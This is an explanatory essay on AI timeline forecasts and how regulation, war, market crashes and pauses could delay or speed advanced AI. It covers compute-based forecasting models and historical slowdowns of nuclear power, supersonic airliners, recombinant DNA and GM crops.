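# How regulation, war, markets and politics could delay or speed up advanced AI

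## What an AI timeline is and how outside events can move it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some people give a single year, but careful forecasters give a probability distribution, usually as the three dates by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI will have reached that level. These dates can be decades apart. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). He has since moved his forecast earlier.

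Those dates refer to a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Other forecasters aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost everything a person can, or at "transformative" AI, which Epoch AI's *The future of AI* treats as roughly the same threshold. Forecasts depend heavily on the milestone chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

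Lifland and his co-authors' dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The group's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The published date therefore leaves out the effect of a moratorium or any other interruption, meaning an event outside AI research that slows or stops it for a time. Anyone who wants to know when the AI will actually arrive has to account for these separately. Some outside events, such as a government crash program, could also bring the date forward.

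### How capable AI is in late 2026

The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that train them, has moved quickly. The most common measure of its progress is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes successfully half the time. Evaluators time human experts on many tasks, estimate how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also gives a stricter version that requires 80 percent success. Neither version measures how long the AI itself takes.

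On METR's original chart, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, and the gains on tasks with checkable answers still followed an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's write-up of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

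The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's calculations while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

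Testing models on tasks with checkable answers also overstates their ability. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. Companies can train an AI intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, but these don't include choosing a promising research direction, which is one of the skills an AI would need to take over AI research entirely.

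### The inputs and how they feed one another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes progress at the frontier to compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing work used to train and run AI, and it depends on the number and quality of the chips and how long they run. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Progress also depends on the researchers who find better methods and the money that pays for all of this.

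Economists often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does. A company that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. In principle, an outside event that halves either factor therefore halves effective compute.

The effects of training compute and better techniques are hard to separate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier. Among models behind the frontier, better techniques did much more to cut the compute a developer needs. That would make the leading companies the most exposed to a chip shortage. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns in *The least understood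 driver of AI progress* that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be better data, or a handful of methods that work mainly at large scale. If a method helps only developers who can afford a huge training run, a statistical comparison may attribute to chips some gains that came partly from the method.

Compute also matters in a second way, because researchers need it for experiments to find better methods, as Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* points out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, with 64 percent going to research and development that makes AI more capable, 19 percent to serving customers, and the rest to safeguards, other research and idle chips.

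AI developers use compute both to train models and to run experiments, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate *g*, research raises algorithmic efficiency at a rate of *r* × *g*, where *r* reflects how readily research effort turns into better methods. Effective compute then grows at (1 + *r*) × *g*, so halving *g* halves its growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this reasoning to estimate that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, or cut it by about 45 percent if the number of human researchers keeps growing as before.

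That calculation leaves out AI that does research itself, and by late 2026 AI does a good deal of it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can check whether progress sped up more easily than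 they can check by how much.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, the extra labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He is least confident in the second step, because a company needs chips to run experiments however many AI researchers it has. He thinks a chip shortage could still slow research, though it has not so far. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, roughly estimates that a company with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

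Money creates a slower feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, and that revenue, or investment made in expectation of it, pays for researchers, data and capital expenditure (company spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips). Because the loops feed each other, an event that changes one input eventually affects the others. For example, a company that loses its investors buys fewer chips, runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements.

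### Four routes to the arrival date

Larsen and Dean argue that any proposal that slows AI must either reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. The same is true of events that slow AI unintentionally. It helps to separate events that change the inputs from events that change what companies may do with them, because a government can restore a permission in a day, but a chip factory takes much longer to build.

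**An event can change the amount of compute available** by affecting the supply of chips, the electricity to run them or the money to buy them. The effect depends largely on whether the event affects machines already in place. If new chips stop arriving, existing data centers keep running, so compute stops growing but doesn't fall. A power cut reduces compute immediately. Government funding for data centers increases compute, but only as fast as builders and chipmakers can deliver.

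**An event can slow down or speed up research** by affecting the people, experiments or AI assistants that produce better methods. Immigration rules could do this, and so could a state that gathers its best scientists into one project. A regulator could also restrict only the scientists' tools. Under one option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies could use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow a company only a little while its AI barely helps with research, and more as the AI improves.

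**Permission to train.** A law, a court or a company's own decision can rule out a training run, cap its size or bar certain data from it. A pause is a deliberate stop to training more capable models, by one company or several. Pacing means that companies deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable but supports a slowdown. Some progress would continue even under a strict pause. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that under its own version of a pause, which would turn all of a company's compute over to customers, engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

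**Permission to release.** A government or a company can also keep a finished model from the public. This doesn't change what the model can do, but it can affect later models indirectly. The company loses sales that would have helped fund the next model, and it can't learn from customers' use. However, it can use the chips that would have served those customers for research. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, moving all customer compute to research would give the research teams about 30 percent more compute. A ban on release could therefore speed up a company's next model for a while, if its investors stayed patient.

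A single event may affect the timeline in several of these ways, some of which delay advanced AI while others speed it up. A war could cut the supply of chips while leading governments to spend far more on AI.

### Telling delays apart

Estimates of how far an event would move the date often disagree because people have different kinds of delay in mind.

People sometimes confuse a one-time delay with slower growth. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a milestone is five doublings away, reaching it takes 20 months. A three-month halt to all progress makes that 23. If instead compute growth halves and horizon growth drops by 45 percent, as in the estimate above, each doubling takes a little over seven months and the milestone is about 36 months away. If the milestone is ten doublings away, the halt still delays it by three months, but the slower growth delays it by almost three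 years. Modest but lasting restrictions can therefore cause a longer delay than severe short ones, especially in the forecasts of people who think the milestone is far off.

A halt in training may also delay advanced AI by less time than the halt lasts. New chips keep arriving during the halt, and the unused compute that builds up, called a compute overhang, allows faster progress once training resumes. This can make up for some of the lost time.

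The second confusion is between a delay to one company or country and a delay to the world's frontier. A timeline normally concerns the first AI anywhere to reach the milestone. Suppose the leading company stops for six months while its nearest rival, two months behind, continues at its usual speed. The rival catches up after two months, so the frontier is delayed by two months, not six. A company or country's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival, and in this simple case it is the longest the leader can delay the frontier by stopping alone.

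However, rivals do not always keep their usual speed when the leader slows down, so the delay could be longer than the leader's lead. Some rivals rely on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and others may copy or steal the leader's methods. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill. Amodei similarly says that a developer that is ahead speeds up the whole field.

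People also confuse delays in training with delays in release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government's intervention in June 2026 took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Customers lost access, but the models had already been trained. Whether such an episode moves a timeline depends on the milestone. A company can reach the Automated Coder milestone internally, so a ban on release barely affects when that happens, whereas a forecast of when AI will do most paid work has to include every month that the public waits for access.

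Each of these delays depends on an event that may not happen. Forecasters express the chance of such an event as a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 2 percent a month compounds to about 22 percent over a year and 52 percent over three. A milestone three years off is therefore much more exposed to interruptions than one due next year, even if the hazard rate does not rise.

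## How timeline forecasts handle wars, laws and crashes

Some forecasters state that they leave out interruptions. Others multiply their forecast by the chance that none occurs, or change an input such as compute and recalculate the date. These methods give very different dates, partly because forecasters use them to answer different questions.

### Leaving interruptions out

The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't thought much about this, and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns. They then decided to assume the fastest technically feasible progress, which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The 2023 survey of AI academics similarly told respondents to assume that science continues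 undisrupted.

Leaving government action out of a forecast makes sense because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens if it does nothing. A forecast that included the chance of government action would give a later date, which would make action look less urgent.

The drawback is that people quote the date as an unconditional prediction. The condition clearly rules out a regulator's order, but it is vague about a war or a stock market crash, which slows AI without anyone choosing to. Forecasters could include such an event in the project's model only by changing how much compute it assumes companies will have. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted in August that the model's input data dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more spending on AI. A crash would require lowering the spending estimate instead.

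The late dates in the forecast don't account for interruptions either. The model gave Halstead a 70 percent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 percent because the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't thought of, not to allow for wars or bans.

### Multiplying the chances of getting through

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does account for interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which asked how likely it was that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten things that all had to go right. Five concern technology and production, such as cheap robots and enough chips, and the other five require the world to avoid particular interruptions.

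| Interruption | Chance of avoiding it | How they reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | A guess, on the view that governments will act once jobs and security seem at risk |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | A guess; very capable but expensive AI might advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | A 40% chance of severe war by 2042, times a 75% chance that it pushes AI past the deadline |
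| Pandemic | 90% | A 5% chance of a long enough delay from a natural pandemic and 5% from an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | A 0.5% yearly chance, or about 10% over 20 years, with half of depressions causing a long enough delay |

The forecast's five probabilities of avoiding an interruption multiply to 38 percent, which implies a 62 percent chance that some interruption would push AI past 2043 in a world otherwise on track. The probabilities for the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1 percent, and all ten multiply to 0.4 percent.

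The interruptions therefore contribute little to the "less than 1 percent" estimate, since removing them all would raise it only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. The estimate is low mainly because of its technical assumptions, especially the 16 percent chance that running an AI would cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work.

Their treatment of rare events is more useful. An event that happens once a century has an 18 percent chance of happening within 20 years, and the chance that at least one of five such events happens in that time is 63 percent. They also thought that if AI did arrive by 2043, it would probably do so in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They told readers who expect AI within five or ten years to lower the odds of interruption substantially. For war, if the yearly risk is constant and adds up to 40 percent over 19 years,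 the risk over five years is only about 13 percent.

Critics mostly attacked the conditioning, because the probabilities can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. One critic pointed out that the fifth technical step requires a huge expansion of chip production, which would make the world far less dependent on Taiwan, the source of most of the war risk. Sanders accepted that he and his co-author might have anchored on where chips are made today. The same critic argued that heavy regulation would also slow progress in algorithms and chips, so if both had advanced quickly, there would probably be no heavy regulation.

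He also objected that if the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, a war has hardly any time to derail them. Sanders replied that the steps are not in chronological order. The first five give the chance of success without interruptions, and the rest give the chance that an interruption strikes a world that would otherwise have succeeded. This answers the timing objection, but it weakens some of the paper's reasoning, which raised the odds of war and engineered pandemics partly by assuming that very capable AI would already exist. Sanders said he expected such AI well before it became cheap enough to count.

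The list also has no events that speed AI up. The critic added three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AI, and an economic boom. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting the world on track raised the overall estimate from 0.4 to about 14 percent. He conceded that a boost would be less likely to put a world decades behind back on schedule than a war would be to delay one that was barely on schedule. But at 1 percent each, the three boosts would still raise the estimate to about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including them is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

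Finally, the method counts any delay past the 2043 deadline as a failure, whatever its length. A war that moves AI from 2042 to 2044 counts the same as one that moves it to 2090, while a war that moves it from 2030 to 2035 doesn't count. The 38 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much later AI would arrive. The method is reasonable for a contest question with a deadline, and the paper does give much better odds after 2043.

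### From a yearly hazard to a delay

To estimate the delay from an interruption, a forecaster needs its hazard rate (the chance that it starts in a given year) and its length. Suppose a war has a 5 percent chance of starting in any year and would set AI back by three years. If AI is four years away, the chance that war comes first is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent, and the mean delay is 19 percent of three years, or about 0.6 years. If AI is 15 years away, the chance rises to 54 percent and the mean delay to 1.6 years.

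The median behaves differently. If the forecaster knew for certain that AI would take four years without a war, the risk of war would not change the median, because there is an 81 percent chance that no war happens in that time. For longer forecasts, the median stays the same until the chance of war passes 50 percent, at about 13.5 years, and then jumps by the full three years. Real forecasts are uncertain about the date even without a war, which smooths out the jump. The last row of the table assumes that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between now and twice the median time.

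| | AI 4 years away | AI 15 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that war comes first | 19% | 54% |
| Mean delay | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Shift in the median, if the no-war date is certain | None | 3 years |
| Shift in the median, if the no-war date is spread evenly | 0.4 years | 1.6 years |

Interruptions mostly make a forecast's late dates later, because its late scenarios leave more years in which something can go wrong. In the four-year case with an evenly spread date, the date by which AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving becomes less than a week later, while the 90 percent date becomes about a year later.

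The example assumes that the risk of an interruption depends only on how much time passes. That suits natural pandemics, but AI progress can provoke a law or a war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the odds of both to rise as advanced AI got closer. If governments act when AI reaches a certain ability, the chance of an interruption may be about the same whether AI gets there in two years or in twenty. People who expect advanced AI soon can safely give little weight to ordinary recessions, but not to a political reaction to AI.

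The three-year delay is also a simplification. A war that starts shortly before the milestone, when most of the chips are already installed, might cause a much shorter delay, and companies could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

### Changing an input

A forecaster can assume how a war would affect compute and calculate the resulting delay, instead of assuming the delay directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, derives a rule for this calculation, which is that time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The derivation uses four quantities: the time horizon, training compute (*C*), experiment compute (*E*) and algorithmic efficiency (*A*).

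1. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*. The horizon's growth rate is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent.
2. They borrow a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate, in which *A* grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. More experiments speed up progress, and λ sets by how much. Past improvements make new ones harder to find, and β sets how much harder.
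3. That rate settles down by itself. When experiments multiply faster than ideas get harder to find, the fraction rises and *A* speeds up; when *A* runs ahead, the fraction falls and *A* slows. The fraction is stable only when *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. With compute growing as quickly as it has been, *A* gets most of the way there within months.
4. If companies keep splitting their research compute in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate, *g*. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.
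5. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model that is possible only if γ is constant as well, so the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of *g*.

The last step is the easiest to test. If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

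The line flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the larger models' compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The result rests on only two families, and the paper doesn't call it decisive. If γ does fall as models get larger, compute slowdowns would cause longer delays than the paper's main forecast implies. Allowing for this increased the delay to AI that can do week-long tasks from two years to seven.

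The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but the slowdown delays this to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI would reach stricter milestones later and more of the progress toward them would come after growth in compute has slowed.

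That forecast accounts for a company reaching the limits of its budget, but not for wars or bans. The rule works with any path for compute, though, and the accompanying online calculator lets people enter their own. Someone worried about export controls or an investment bust can enter a path with fewer chips and see the new date.

The rule works less well for a sudden stop, because it exaggerates the damage in the first months of a blockade. Taken literally, it implies that the horizon would stop growing as soon as chip deliveries ended. But under the equation in step 2, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would keep finding improvements, though more slowly as the easy ones ran out.

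### What the compute rule leaves out

A larger problem is that the rule assumes only compute, never labor, limits research. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker said that their forecast holds only until such a singularity begins.

The rule was based on a seven-month doubling time for time horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. For the rule to produce that, compute would have to grow about as much in one year as it used to in two, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent speedup.

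AI research assistance can't account for all of the difference either. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the tasks METR used until January, and 89 days on its revised set (METR 2026). Progress was therefore already much faster than the seven-month trend before AI was doing much of the research. Davidson attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

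The faster trend changes which interruptions matter. METR's best public result in November was a horizon of 27 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 more doublings, which would take until about September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. If the measured horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible, that date would move by about four months in either direction. A compute slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to affect this milestone, although the 2025 forecast had the same kind of slowdown delaying it by four years.

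AI workers should also make research less sensitive to compute. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker added labor to their equations, they counted only human researchers, whose number at OpenAI was growing 1.6-fold a year. If the total research workforce, including AI, grows as fast as compute, then in the same equations halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about a third instead of by half. The true figure is probably in between, because AI workers also run on chips, so a shortage would leave companies with fewer AI workers.

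### Simulating a policy in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model tries to represent these connections directly. It tracks how compute, human researchers and AI labor together raise effective compute, which in turn supplies more AI labor. The forecasters use time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires.

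They prefer the evidence on programmers, which also allows a much simpler forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimated in August that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponded to a 20-fold speedup. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. This kind of extrapolation doesn't include chips or money, so nobody can use it to estimate the effect of a war or a law.

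In August the forecasters made the full model more realistic. It had previously treated a better method as useful the moment researchers found it. It now simulates the leading company's training runs, since a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from a new method. Less compute therefore slows AI down, because researchers can run fewer experiments, companies can do less training, and fewer AI workers are available to help.

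The project used the model to test a rule that would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. The forecasters assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly, so the effective share is about 10 percent.

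The rule for compute growth gives a rough estimate of the delay. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company spends 64 percent of its compute on improving capabilities, and the policy would cut that by a factor of about six. If the remaining research compute grew fivefold a year, as training compute has, it would take about 14 months to recover, leaving progress that far behind but not permanently slower. Rising sales might pay for some of that growth, but a simulation also has to account for the AI workers the company would lose.

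In the simulation, the restrictions begin when a company reaches Automated Coder. They do not change the date of that milestone, but they lengthen the time from then until AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. The forecasters also simulated earlier starts, which delay Automated Coder but add less time after it. They compared these limits with the nine-month rule for AI used in research, under which progress is faster at first and slower later.

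These simulations can be no more accurate than the model's assumptions about AI research, and in November those assumptions turned out to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive.

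The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and the whole group now expects it in 2027. For a milestone about a year away, the 5 percent yearly risk of war would add less than two months to the mean date, far less than the forecasters' revision between August and November.

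## Technologies slowed by accidents, politics and money

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30 percent chance of delaying AI past 2043, a figure they called a guess. Earlier technologies allow a rough check on it. Governments, protesters and lenders have slowed several valuable ones by anywhere from seven months to several decades, though the causes are often disputed. US nuclear power, the best-known case, was in financial trouble well before the Three Mile Island accident.

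### Nuclear power in the United States

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation did little harm. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts the average dose nearby below what a person gets from natural sources in two days. But the industry no longer started new plants. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011*, regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974, 13 in 1978, 2 in 1979 and none from 1980 to 2011.

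Utilities began to retreat from nuclear power years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By the end of September 1974 they had postponed 70 reactors they had ordered, because demand for electricity was lower than expected and inflation made it hard to raise money, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and about 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979 (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). In 1978, for example, a New Jersey company dropped a plan for two floating reactors off the coast, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*.

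A reactor costs a great deal before it sells any electricity, so a utility that orders one is relying on demand many years ahead. Demand grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3 percent after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and in 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then peaked near 20 percent around 1980. Koomey and Hultman also point to a 1978 law that opened the market to independent power companies, after which investors rather than customers bore the risk of cost overruns.

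Reactors begun in the late 1970s also took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger blames the regulator, which kept tightening its safety rules and changed them while plants were being built. Companies made things worse by sometimes starting construction with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, the reverse of what usually happens. More than half of the rise came from things other than the reactor's hardware, such as supervising workers on site. Either changing rules or bad management could explain much of that. South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the US cost, so high US costs aren't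 inherent in the technology.

Poberejsky and Gex think the accident mattered far more. They compared the United States after 1979 with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before then. They estimate that the United States has about 200 fewer reactors than it would have had without the accident. They accept the figure for early cancellations, which Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated in *Three Mile Island*, but reply that utilities abandoned only 3 reactors in mid-construction before the accident and 32 between 1980 and 1984.

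Abandoning a half-built plant costs much more than cancelling an order, so the abandoned plants are the best evidence that the accident mattered. But interest rates were very high in those years and there was surplus capacity, and comparing the United States with other countries can't separate the accident's effect from that of other American troubles at the time. The same problem affects the 72 percent fall in worldwide reactor construction that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, links to the accident. Most plausibly, financial pressures ended new orders, while the accident contributed to the cancellation of plants already under construction and made it harder for orders to return.

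The slowdown took years to affect the supply of power because utilities finished many of the plants they had already started. The number of working reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Congress tried to revive construction in 2005 with tax credits and loan guarantees, and by late 2008 companies had announced up to 30 new reactors. Then natural gas became cheap and most of the projects went on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

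Utilities gave up on two half-built reactors in South Carolina in 2017. The owners of Plant Vogtle in Georgia expected two new units to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. The units opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, as EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) reports. The first began selling power 44 years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then Congress had been subsidizing new reactors for almost two decades, but the industry had not regained the ability to build them cheaply.

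Nuclear power fared differently in other countries. In response to the 1973 oil crisis, France's government announced, without a parliamentary debate, a program to build reactors. The country now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, though the program's costs rose too. China, India and Russia are still building reactors. Germany's government cancelled extensions to its reactors' licenses three days after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023.

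Japan has officially attributed one death to Fukushima's radiation. By the estimates Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. It saved about $0.2 billion a year on waste and accident risk. Public fear explains the closures better than construction costs do, because the plants were already running.

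### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 to end it. Opponents objected to the expense, the possible damage to the ozone layer and above all the sonic boom, which people hear all along an aircraft's path. The government had tested booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil flights faster than sound over US land.

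Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for a few months in 1977 and 1978.

Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the American ban on overland supersonic flight took effect and before that autumn's oil shock. They could anticipate the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970, but Concorde also carried only about 100 people and burned far more fuel per passenger than Boeing's new 747. Concorde's only fatal crash came in July 2000, so the crash cannot explain why no airline except British Airways and Air France had bought one in the previous quarter of a century.

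In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight and set a noise standard instead. By then there had been no scheduled supersonic passenger flights for more than 21 years. Governments and manufacturers everywhere had stopped their supersonic airliner programs, including those outside the reach of American law. Their aircraft all lost money, and the ban made the losses worse by closing the routes across the United States.

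### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. The letter named two kinds of experiment, urged caution about a third and relied on scientists to comply. Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, overstates this as a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA work.

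The letter also called for a conference, which gave the moratorium a natural end. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments, with more secure laboratories for riskier ones, and to keep a few off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar guidelines a condition of its grants.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the American rules took nearly two years to settle. Neither an accident nor cost played any part. Few people could do the experiments, and they knew one another and were worried by their own work. Scientists in other countries largely held off too, and little commercial money was yet at stake. Afterwards the field moved fast. The company Genentech announced in 1978 that its bacteria could make human insulin, and American patients could buy the drug within about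 five years. Heninger points out that the rules remain stricter than before 1974, but they did not stop an industry from growing.

### Modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved several genetically modified crops in the 1990s, but after October 1998 it approved no more for about five and a half years. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified food. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweet corn for import.

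Europeans turned against genetically modified crops after a failure of trust in food safety, not an accident with the crops themselves. Shoppers had recently learned that mad cow disease could probably pass to people who ate beef, after officials had assured them that beef was safe, and they were unwilling to trust similar assurances about modified food. Environmental groups campaigned against modified ingredients, and supermarkets took them off their shelves. Farmers elsewhere were buying the seeds eagerly, so cost was not the obstacle. The area under modified crops worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to about 81 million in 2004, mostly in the Americas.

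The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The ruling changed little on European farms. Two decades after the freeze began, EU farmers still grew only one modified crop, an insect-resistant corn approved in 1998, and more than half of member governments had opted out of growing it. The delay mostly affected Europe itself, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

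### How AI Impacts chose its cases

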